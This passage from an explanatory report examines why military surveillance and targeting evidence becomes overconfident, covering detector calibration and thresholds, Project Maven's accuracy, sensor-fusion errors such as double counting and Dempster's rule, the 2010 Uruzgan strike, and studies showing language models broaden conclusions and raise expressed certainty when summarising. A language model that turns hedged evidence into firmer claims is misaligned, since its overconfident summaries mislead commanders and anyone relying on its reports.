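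Temperature scaling, the usual repair, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number. The researchers had fitted that number on clean pictures, and it could not make up for the damage done by cloud. A more elaborate method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. A buyer could not have picked the right model in advance, because the ranking by calibration on clean pictures bore almost no relation to the ranking under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues also examined 152 papers on models for overhead imagery and found none that reported a calibration measure.

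Those models classified whole pictures without drawing boxes, and the damage to the pictures was artificial. Evidence from detectors is more mixed. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a driving study, the scores of the YOLO family, a popular type of fast detector, held fairly steady in bad weather, while those of detectors built on transformers (the kind of network behind language models) became less reliable. A transformer-based detector performed best overall on the military footage from France and Norway. If the driving result carries over, the detector that finds vehicles best could also have less reliable scores in bad weather.

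### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, and the price depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are launchers. It flags 90% of the launchers and 2% of everything else. That gives 90 true flags and 198 false ones, so about 31% of the 288 flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

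where b is the base rate, d the share of launchers that the detector flags and f the share of other objects that it flags. For nine flags in ten to be right at the same detection rate, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%, or ten of the 9,900 other objects.

The next table places that case between two others, also with invented figures.

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
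|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 792 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds 20 more launchers and adds about eight false flags for each one. Lowering it further to 0.2 finds seven more launchers and adds about 85 false flags for each.

If the scores were calibrated, a staff could work out the threshold by comparing the harm from a missed launcher with the harm from a false flag. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, flagging is worthwhile whenever the chance of a launcher exceeds 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The harm from a false flag is hard to estimate, because it may be a minute of an analyst's time if the analyst rejects it and far more if nobody does.

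De Maio and Becker's simulation included a trade-off between detecting targets and avoiding false alarms. When the probability of detection rose from 0.6 to 0.9, false alarms rose from 0.6 to 4.5 per scan for the better of two sensor systems and from 3.6 to 19.8 for the worse one. The researchers chose these values to represent plausible systems rather than measuring them in the field. A low detection threshold can also push real targets out of view, because false alarms take up space on the display. One view showed the pilot at most 18 detections, but in the busiest condition the worse system produced about 32 on average, including false alarms. To see the rest, the pilot had to switch to another view and step through the sensor frames that contained detections.

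A threshold can also become unsuitable when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reviews experiments that set their thresholds once, on familiar data, and this does not guarantee any particular miss rate on other data. Suppose fog cuts the detection of launchers from 90% to 60% and leaves the false flags unchanged. The number of missed launchers rises from 10 to 40, but the analyst's queue only shrinks from 288 flags to 258, which the analyst might mistake for ordinary variation.

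### What is public about Maven's accuracy

According to The Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while the rate for Project Maven's software was closer to 60%, and 30% in snow. Those figures are now out of date. They were also hard to interpret at the time, because lowering a detector's threshold can increase the share of tanks it finds, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

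No comparable official figure appears to have come out since. On its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) says Maven can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy". DefenseScoop (2026) described the organisations in charge of Maven as "largely tight-lipped" about it. They are more open about its scale, as the user numbers Harper reported show. Shabibi's (2026) investigation for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. Because so little data is public, this finding weakens the claim that accuracy improved but doesn't establish that it stayed the same or fell.

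The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists no entry for Maven among the Department-wide or Army programmes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Timing may explain the omission. Tom's Hardware reported that the decision to make the Maven Smart System a formal programme and put the Army in charge of its contracts came in March 2026, after that fiscal year had ended. Testing may also have been classified, as is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019).

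Pressure to field software quickly may limit what testers can learn. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a Pentagon board can now waive testing requirements that are not set by statute, and the department's AI strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that in February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list covered 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. More test slots would help, but DOT&E wrote in January 2025 that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately test software and AI models. A detector's good result at one test range in summer does not show how many vehicles it will miss in another country in winter.

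## How can fusion make a wrong answer look more certain?

Staff who cannot rely on one detector's label can look for a second source, which often helps. If two cameras each measure a truck's position along a road with a typical error of two metres, their errors will sometimes be in opposite directions, and averaging will cancel part of the error. A second source can also make labels more reliable. Suppose a radar and a camera each mistake one bus in ten for a launcher. If their mistakes have different causes, both will mislabel only about one bus in a hundred, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than either report alone.

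The gain from fusing two sources depends on their errors being independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. If the errors are not independent, fusion may raise the reported confidence while leaving the answer as wrong as before.

### Two reports, one image

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. In odds form it is

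odds after the reports = odds before × ratio for report 1 × ratio for report 2

where each ratio compares how often such a report appears when the claim is true with how often it appears when the claim is false. Take the low building where the truck stopped, and suppose that one such building in ten is a fuel depot, so the odds start at 1 to 9. An analyst who writes "depot" for 90% of real depots and for 10% of other buildings produces reports with a ratio of 9. The first report brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent report brings them to 9 to 1, or 90%.

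Suppose the second report only repeats the first analyst's reading of a satellite image. It would have appeared whether or not the building was a depot, so its ratio is 1 and the right answer is still 50%. A staff that multiplies by 9 anyway makes a common-source error, which means treating reports as independent when they rest on the same observation.

| Reports of a depot | Probability if the reports are independent | Probability if all repeat one reading of one image |
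|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 90% | 50% |
| Three | 98.8% | 50% |

Many real cases fall in between. A second analyst may study the same image afresh, but a water tank that looked like a fuel tank to the first will probably look like one to the second. Say that, once the first has written "depot", the second agrees 96% of the time if the building is a depot and 60% of the time if it is not. The second report then has a ratio of 1.6 and raises the probability from 50% to about 62%. (Reviewers who check each other's work can be dependent in the same way.)

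To catch a common-source error, someone has to trace each report back to its original observation. If that observation is an image, a serial number attached to every statement derived from it would be enough, even if the number revealed nothing else about the source. But such numbers are easily lost. An analyst may write "imagery indicates" without citing the frame, an agency may remove the details to protect a source before sharing the report, or the receiving system may have no field for the number.

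This fault is called circular reporting when it occurs among human sources. One agency passes a report to a second, which rewords it. The new version then reaches a third agency or returns to the first, where it looks like confirmation. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) models people who pass recommendations to their friends. It marks as wrong the formula that multiplies the friends' beliefs as if they were independent.

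The Iraqi informant code-named Curveball is a famous case of one source being given too much weight. According to Brink News' *How the Intelligence Community Makes Decisions*, the informant produced many reports about biological weapons, including mobile production units, and later admitted to fabricating them. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, puts Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations at the centre of its records on the case and calls the speech the Bush administration's most powerful public argument for invading Iraq. The problem was repetition more than circulation, since all the reports came from one person. Counting that person once would have limited the damage but not revealed the fabrication. In the depot example, an honest informant with a ratio of 9 raises the probability from 10% to 50%, while a fabricator who would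 tell the same story either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave it at 10%.

### Data incest

Engineers who build sensor networks call the same fault data incest, or rumour propagation. They usually measure uncertainty by variance, the average squared error, so a typical error of two metres means a variance of 4. When two estimates are independent, their inverse variances add:

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

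Combining two independent estimates, each with a variance of 4 square metres, gives one with a variance of 2, and the typical error falls from 2 metres to 1.4. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the error stays at 2 metres, but naive fusion treats the two as independent and still gives a variance of 2.

Loops make this overconfidence worse. If two stations hold copies of one estimate and repeatedly exchange and fuse them, the reported variance halves every round. After five rounds it has fallen from 4 to 0.125, which implies a typical error of 35 centimetres, while the real one is still two metres. New measurements then do little to correct the estimate, because a tracker gives them less weight when its own reported variance is low. A new measurement with variance 4 should get half the weight here, but it would get only 3%.

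In *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) simulated a car and a truck that tracked a van approaching a junction and exchanged their estimates. Naive fusion did fairly well at first. As the double counting built up, the calculated uncertainty became too small, so new measurements got too little weight and the estimated path overshot the van's turn. This was only one example, though the researchers describe its result as typical.

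They also show that estimates can become dependent without any exchange of data. If two trackers both predict that a truck will drive straight, they will be wrong in the same direction when it turns. Sensors that interfere with each other can also share errors. So even a perfect record of every exchange would not account for all the dependence.

If the shared information came from an exchange between nodes, a receiver can sometimes subtract it exactly. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes channel filters, data structures that track what two nodes have in common. They are straightforward to set up if the network branches like a tree or links every node to every other, but data can reach a military staff by many irregular routes. In a small example from *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013), node 5 receives estimates from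 nodes 3 and 4, both of which have already used the estimates of nodes 1 and 2. Node 5 can remove the double counting by subtracting the two original estimates. Without the link from node 2 to node 5, it can't do this exactly, because it no longer has node 2's estimate to subtract. In a similar network in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015), one early estimate would count three times without the correction.

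An estimate therefore has to be sent with its provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it, and sometimes with the original data. In *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck propose an algorithm that tracks dependencies without a central fusion node. However, Forsling and colleagues expect large networks of vehicles to exchange so much data that nobody can track which sensor extracted what.

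### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a rule in the 1990s for fusing two estimates when nobody knows how far they depend on each other. It is called covariance intersection:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, such as a truck's position on a map, and P₁ and P₂ are their covariance matrices, which give the variance in each direction and how errors in different directions vary together. The fused estimate is x and its covariance is P. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much each estimate contributes. Software normally chooses the ω that minimizes either the sum of the variances in P or the determinant of P, which reflects the size of the whole region of uncertainty.

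Without the weights, this would be naive fusion. Because the weights add up to one, information that both estimates share counts only once. For two copies with variance 4, the inverse variance is ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4 for every ω, so the fused variance is still 4. The rule is conservative, meaning it never understates the uncertainty, however strongly the two estimates depend on each other, if neither estimate understated its own. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches it as the principled choice for unknown correlations.

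Because it is cautious, covariance intersection loses precision when the sensors' errors really are independent. Two independent estimates with variance 4 should fuse to a variance of 2, but covariance intersection leaves it at 4. With variances of 1 and 4, the best weight is ω = 1, which ignores the second sensor completely and gives a variance of 1, although independent fusion would have reached 0.8. The rule does better when sensors have different strengths. If one camera has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection gives 1.8 in each direction. This is twice the 0.9 that independence would allow, but overall a clear improvement on either camera alone.

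Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, proved that covariance intersection is optimal for two estimates with completely unknown correlation, so no rule of the same kind can do better on the same information. It is not necessarily optimal for three or more. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, extended the proof to pairs in which each estimate covers only part of what the user wants to know. A staff that wants more precision has to learn something about how the estimates depend on each other. For the two cameras, a record that established independence would halve the stated variance. Most cases involve partial knowledge of the dependence, which *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) describes as a field of active research.

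### Matching the wrong truck

Covariance intersection also assumes that both estimates concern the same object. If the inputs are the positions of two trucks 300 metres apart, each with variance 4, equal weighting produces a single position halfway between them, again with variance 4, even though there may be no truck there.

Association, the matching step, therefore has to come first. A typical tracker predicts where each known vehicle should be in the next frame, draws a zone called a gate around that point, sized according to the uncertainty, and pairs the vehicle with a detection inside the gate. When two trucks pass each other under a bridge, the tracker may swap their tracks. The label "fuel tanker" then follows the wrong truck, and every clear view of that truck makes its position look more certain without correcting its identity.

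Double counting can also cause association errors. Suppose the gate extends three standard deviations from the estimate, where the standard deviation is the square root of the estimate's variance plus the new measurement's variance. If both variances are 4, the gate reaches 8.5 metres. If five rounds of data incest have cut the estimate's stated variance to 0.125, it reaches only 6.1 metres. A detection seven metres away then falls outside the gate, so the software may start a new track and show two trucks on the commander's map where there is only one.

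Matching reports from different kinds of source is harder still, since a radio signal has no outline to compare with a picture. Suppose the image has brought the probability of a depot to 50%, and an intercepted transmission would raise it to 90% if it came from the truck. Suppose that, given everything known, there is a 40% chance that it did, and that if it didn't, it has no bearing on the depot. The right answer is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50%, or 66%. Software that picks the most likely match and discards the alternatives would report 50%. If the chance of a match were 60%, the right answer would be 74%, but the same software would report 90%.

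Some trackers keep several pairings open until later data can decide between them. That uncertainty may be lost when a track is passed to another system. Clark and Campbell, in *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters*, note that trackers typically output estimated positions and other states, which do not behave like ordinary observations and so are hard for other trackers to use as input. To find a swap, an analyst needs the time and sensor of each observation behind a track, as well as the rejected pairings and their scores. These records are bulky, and a receiving system that renumbers every track can break the link to them even if the sender has kept them.

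### Zadeh's example

One well-known fusion rule can make the fused answer completely certain even when the sources flatly contradict each other, though one would reasonably expect the contradiction to make it less certain.

The rule belongs to Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed to represent ignorance as well as belief. A source distributes a total belief of 1 over the possibilities and may give some of it to a set, such as "tanker or launcher", without choosing between them. To combine two independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each belief of one by each belief of the other. Each product counts towards the possibilities that the two beliefs share. Where they share none, the products add up to the conflict, K. The rule discards K and divides the remaining products by 1 − K so that they total 1 again.

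Lotfi Zadeh, the mathematician who founded fuzzy logic, criticized that last step with a medical example. In Dezert, Tchamova and Han's version, from *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, two equally reliable doctors examine a patient.

| | Meningitis | Concussion | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second doctor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
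| After dividing by 1 − K | 0 | 0 | 1 |

K is 0.99, so the rule discards nearly everything the doctors said and makes the tumour certain, although both thought it unlikely. Likewise, if a radar gives 0.9 to "launcher" and 0.1 to "bus", and a camera gives 0.9 to "tanker" and 0.1 to "bus", the fused report identifies the object as a bus with complete certainty.

Zadeh concluded that some evidence should not be combined. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) treat two sources as combinable only if every individual could satisfy both at once. The doctors fail this test because the second doctor allows nothing compatible with meningitis. Yen (2013) replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that Zadeh's restriction does not affect the rule under a different model of what the beliefs mean.

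Other defenders blame the way the example is set up. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a demonstration for a statistics package, credits this argument to a 2005 paper by Haenni. It reworks the case on the grounds that each doctor has considered only two diseases, so the patient's disease should be what one doctor or the other diagnosed. With beliefs of 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, Dempster's rule then puts the odds against a tumour at about 50 to 1. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. A more practical defence is that users should check the level of conflict before they trust the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts this as trivially true but objects that no theory tells users beforehand when to trust the result.

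Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a circuit in which two branches feed three lamps with currents in the doctors' proportions. With both branches on, the currents divided roughly 45%, 45% and 10%, which is the average of the two opinions and far from the rule's answer. This is weak evidence against the rule, because currents add as a result of the wiring and nobody has shown that evidence should behave like current. Averaging also fails to raise confidence when independent sources agree, so two that each give 0.9 to "tanker" would still yield only 0.9.

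The two zeros cause most of the problem. If each doctor moves 0.01 from the favoured disease to the one ruled out, the same rule gives the tumour 36% and the other two diseases 32% each. The defenders are therefore right that a zero is a very strong statement. But a detector with no label for launchers in effect gives "launcher" a zero every time, and fusion software may treat that zero as evidence that no launcher is there.

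Other rules show the conflict in their results. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares rules, one of which gives 0.81 to "meningitis or concussion" and only 0.01 to the tumour by itself. *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination for Fusion* (El-Mahassni, 2019) gives analysts a procedure for choosing among the rules according to their assumptions, and shows that the choice can change the result. Staff should see K whichever rule they use. A value of 0.99 suggests that one source is wrong, or that the radar and the camera were observing different vehicles. Anyone investigating would also need each source's belief values before fusion and the list of labels available to it. A message format with room for only one label and one score leaves out both these details and K.

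### Records that do not age

When a tracker loses sight of a truck, its estimate of the truck's position becomes less certain as time passes. In the equations that Forsling and colleagues use, each time step adds a term for unpredictable movement to the variance. A database of buildings may not increase uncertainty with time in this way, so a site recorded years ago with high confidence keeps that confidence until someone revises the entry.

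Suppose an analyst recorded a building as a barracks ten years ago, with a probability of 95%, and that each year a barracks has a 5% chance of being converted to another use. If none change back, the probability today is about 57%. A new image then shows what looks like a playground, which is nine times as likely to appear if the building is no longer a barracks. Starting from 57%, the probability of a barracks falls to 13%. Starting from the old 95%, it falls only to 68%, and the building stays on the staff's list as a barracks. The outdated record has outweighed better evidence, much as the overconfident tracker failed to respond to the van's turn. The outdated record in the Minab case, which involved a school in Iran, is an error of this type.

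How quickly confidence in a record should fall depends on what the record describes. A truck's position may be useless after ten minutes, while a building's function may stay the same for decades in peacetime but change in a week during a war. An old entry copied into a second database can also look like a second source that agrees with the first.

Many systems display the date a record was last edited instead of the date of the original observation, so a stale record can look current. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a village's name in a ten-year-old entry, the entry can then show today's date.

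## How do summaries and reports change the meaning of the evidence?

A report usually gets shorter on its way to a commander. An analyst may have spent an hour on something the commander will read in a minute, so somebody has to leave things out, and what remains can mislead even if every word of it is true. Suppose an analyst writes:

> At 06:40 on 3 May, infrared video showed four men loading long objects into a pickup outside the low building. The objects may have been rifles, but haze made it hard to tell. On 1 May a patrol saw builders there with scaffolding poles.

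Three people then shorten it in turn, each working only from the version before.

| Version | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shift log | 3 May, 06:40: Four men loaded long objects, possibly rifles, into a pickup outside the low building. | The contrary report about the builders is missing, and so is the reason for doubt. |
| Daily digest | Four men loaded possible weapons into a vehicle outside the low building. | The date is lost, and "rifles" has become a broader category. |
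| Commander's slide | Fighters moving weapons from the low building. | The doubt is gone, and "fighters" is an inference written as an observation. |

The log and the digest contain nothing false. The slide's author changed only a few words of the digest, but the slide may well be false as a result.

Leaving out the builders probably did the most damage. Suppose the video alone makes rifles and poles equally likely, and a patrol is six times as likely to have seen builders there if the objects were poles. Someone who reads the full report would then put the chance of rifles at about 14%, while someone who reads only the log would still put it at 50%. Changing "rifles" to "weapons" is a subtler problem. A careful writer may prefer "weapons" because it is less likely to be wrong, but it also covers mortars and explosives. Without the date, an officer who reads the digest a week later may send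 a patrol to look for a pickup that has long gone.

A summary can also add doubt to a firm sighting by calling it "possible", as happened with reports of children before an American strike in Afghanistan in 2010.

### The Uruzgan strike

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed with 30 Afghan soldiers and police near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for an explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls urged Taliban fighters to prepare an attack. A gunship crew then spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. The team's air controller, who spoke to aircraft for the ground commander, called the vehicles "bad" before a drone had arrived for a closer look (Holder 2021, *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*). In data fusion terms, the vehicles were associated with the radio calls by location alone.

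A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video, as did staff at command posts in Afghanistan. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book by Andrew Cockburn, one screener watched the screen while another typed conclusions, which went by text chat to the crew's mission intelligence coordinator. The coordinator read the messages to the crew, the pilot radioed the air controller, and the controller told the ground commander, who could not see the vehicles. The screeners had no direct line to the controller and did not know what the pilot was telling him.

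The geographer Derek Gregory compared the chat with the radio traffic in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction based on the US investigation's files.

| Time | What the screeners typed | What the crew told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | A possible weapon, "possible rifle" |
| 05:36–05:38 | At least one child, then two children, near an SUV | "Two possible children" |
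| 05:40–05:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | "Potential use of human shields", after the crew saw what they took for a scuffle in the pickup |
| From 07:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be outflanking the team | Nothing of this assessment |

The chat wording comes from messages an intelligence sergeant read aloud to the investigators, and it may not be exact. The sergeant later maintained that every sighting had been called "possible", but none of the messages about children, as read out, contained the word.

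The pilot told investigators that the crew said "possible" when they were unsure of a screener's call. That is a reasonable habit among people watching the same video, but it hid a disagreement from the controller. He heard one uncertain sighting, when the screeners had reported children and the crew did not believe them. The pilot regarded the flanking call as the conservative choice because it protected the troops on the ground.

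At 07:38 the pilot passed on another count: 21 "military-aged males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the screeners, the crew answered that they looked about 12, then called them adolescents. The screeners agreed and soon revised the count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder points out that only the description of the scene had changed in those two minutes.

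Reports of weapons became more certain as people passed them on. At 05:36, two minutes after the screeners reported a "possible weapon", the log at the Kandahar command post recorded that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people "in two groups carrying weapons". The crew and the screeners later agreed that they had seen two weapons, though nobody in the vehicles was armed. Their agreement was weak evidence because both groups were interpreting the same video. Aircraft had also been requested as a precaution, but the helicopter crews were told that the call came from troops already under fire. The blog post *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015) quotes an account that says the crews heard about three weapons and 21 military-aged males but nothing about adolescents or children.

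Some people in the command posts doubted the threat. At about 08:00 a military lawyer in Kandahar read a printout of the chat, watched the video and saw no hostile act or intent. He reasoned that anyone recognisable as a child in such poor video must be fairly young, while the controller had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same sighting. The staff decided to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know this. Shortly before 08:46 he cleared the first helicopters to attack, believing that the vehicles were circling to surround his troops. By one investigator's figures, the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when first seen and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters hit them.

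The dead and wounded were civilians. *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes the passengers as men hoping to find work in Iran, students, shopkeepers, and families going to medical appointments or to see relatives. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured, while Stars and Stripes reports that the Afghan cabinet counted 27 dead.

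#### Who was to blame?

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* adds that he called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also named ineffective command posts, the ground commander's decision and ill-defined terms as causes. The rules defined one of those terms, "positive identification", as reasonable certainty that something was a legitimate military target, but the crews used it to mean that they could make out a weapon. McHale also wanted to ban the term "military-aged male" because it had come to imply hostility. He found no breach of the rules of engagement. Six officers received reprimands or admonishments.

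A second investigation, by the Air Force, accepted the basic facts but judged that McHale had overstated the crew's part. Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, goes further and argues that the best-known record of the strike, the published transcript, encourages people to blame the crew. It contains everything the crew said and heard, but it includes the controller only when he was on their radio channel and leaves out most of the organisation. Someone who starts from the transcript will notice hot-headed remarks in Nevada but will not find the two-hour gap in the Kandahar log, which an officer three weeks into the job was keeping while his seniors slept.

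This objection is stronger against the books and articles that rely on the transcript than against McHale, who listed the command posts first. It also does not clear the crew, who introduced the word "possible" and did not pass on the screeners' doubts about flanking. But an organisation that sends every warning through one sceptical crew should expect to lose some warnings. The screeners could not hear how the pilot had changed their messages, and the command post that had the chat gave the ground commander no analysis of it.

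### What language models do to a summary

Language models now draft some military summaries, including for users of Maven. A model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, selecting from continuations that it scores as likely given the source and the text so far. This procedure does not separately check that the summary keeps a "may" from the source.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they were based on. It looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: replacing a statement about the people studied with one about a whole class, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. The change of tense closely resembles the change on the commander's slide from "loaded" to "moving".

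Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, or 80 when the prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Only the summaries by the Claude models and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Specialists' summaries of 100 medical articles, written for other doctors, did not differ significantly from the originals either. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of those articles as in the specialists' summaries.

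Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source and did not ask whether the evidence might justify a broader claim, so these figures are not rates of false statements. That standard is sensible for an intelligence summary, because a reader who wants a new judgment can ask for one. Although the newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones, all of them are now old, so the results are weak evidence of whether current models are better or worse.

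*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how language models change expressed certainty when they rewrite text. Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. They either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a different audience, as science news or as plain language for a patient. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. Expressed certainty changed in 12.5% to 75% of the rewrites, depending on the model and the task, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

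The radiology sentences are closer to ISR reports than the scientific sentences are, since each describes one particular case in cautious language. Models changed the certainty of the radiology sentences less often, perhaps because there was no familiar general claim to revert to. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences whose certainty it had raised grew from 20% after one round to 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round. A staff that has a model condense a log into a digest and then the digest into a slide creates a similar chain, although real chains also involve people and different instructions.

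Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku, but the largest GPT model did no better than the smallest. Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty cut the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common, so the models were no longer biased towards certainty on average, but an officer reading one summary does not benefit from an opposite error in another.

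The two studies found different effects of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at zero, the least random setting. Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at zero, mostly increases. Both results may be right, because the studies used different models and measured different things, but a staff cannot assume that a low temperature makes summaries faithful.

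Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, which are closer to what a staff would summarise. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims from academic abstracts, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. It changed in only 2% to 5% of the claims from radiology reports. They call these results initial evidence because they had not fully checked this version of the measure against human judgments.

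#### Evidence from intelligence work

Scientific abstracts and radiology reports are stand-ins for intelligence reports, on which there is little direct evidence. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested whether models could extract details such as the group responsible, the start date and the method of attack from full-length reports about hacking campaigns. Output got worse as reports got longer, and the paper warns that tests on short reports overestimate what models can do. Real reports can also contradict themselves, for instance by naming a method of attack in one place and calling it unknown in another. A summary that mentions only the named method would seem clearer than the report but hide the conflict.

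The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes an evaluation of models across an analyst's workflow, from triage through searching to the final report. Models could produce structured drafts during triage and searching, but none wrote final reports that analysts would accept on complex questions such as who was behind an attack. The review found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence led to faster, more accurate or better-calibrated decisions. So there is fair evidence that models change the certainty of a text, but very little about how those changes affect a commander's decisions.

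#### Guessing is a different problem

Some published "hallucination rates" that may look like the missing numbers cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. They give the share of those questions on which it guessed instead of declining to answer.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 300. It gives 180 wrong answers, or 18% of all questions, and leaves 120 unanswered. A model that answers 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the other 600 gives 60 wrong answers but leaves 540 unanswered.

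Tests of this kind often ask a model to recall facts, whereas a summariser has the source in front of it. A model that never guesses could still leave out the builders and their poles. The rates matter more when someone asks a question the documents do not answer, such as who owns the low building, because a model prone to guessing may invent an owner.

### Probability and confidence

US intelligence agencies have rules for some of these problems. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. Under the last rule, the word "fighters" can appear on the commander's slide only if it is marked as a judgment. The directive also defines the words analysts use for probability.

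| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Probability is how likely a claim is to be true, while confidence describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind that estimate. An analyst might judge it likely that the objects were rifles but have low confidence because the judgment rests on one hazy video. Another might reach the same probability with high confidence after checking several independent sources. One new report should usually change the first analyst's estimate much more than the second's.

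The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence because readers easily confuse the two. "We have low confidence that the objects were rifles" sounds as though they probably were not. Software adds to the confusion because the "confidence score" on a detector's label is, at best, a probability. A score of 0.83 doesn't show whether the detector's training data included trucks in snow, so an analyst who reports it as "high confidence" is making a claim that nobody has assessed.

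Fixed definitions help only if readers know and use them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people online what probabilities they understood from statements containing the directive's terms. Without any guide, their answers matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. With the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the figure rose only to 66%. Putting the ranges in a table that readers could open, or in a note that appeared when they pointed at the term, did not substantially improve the match.

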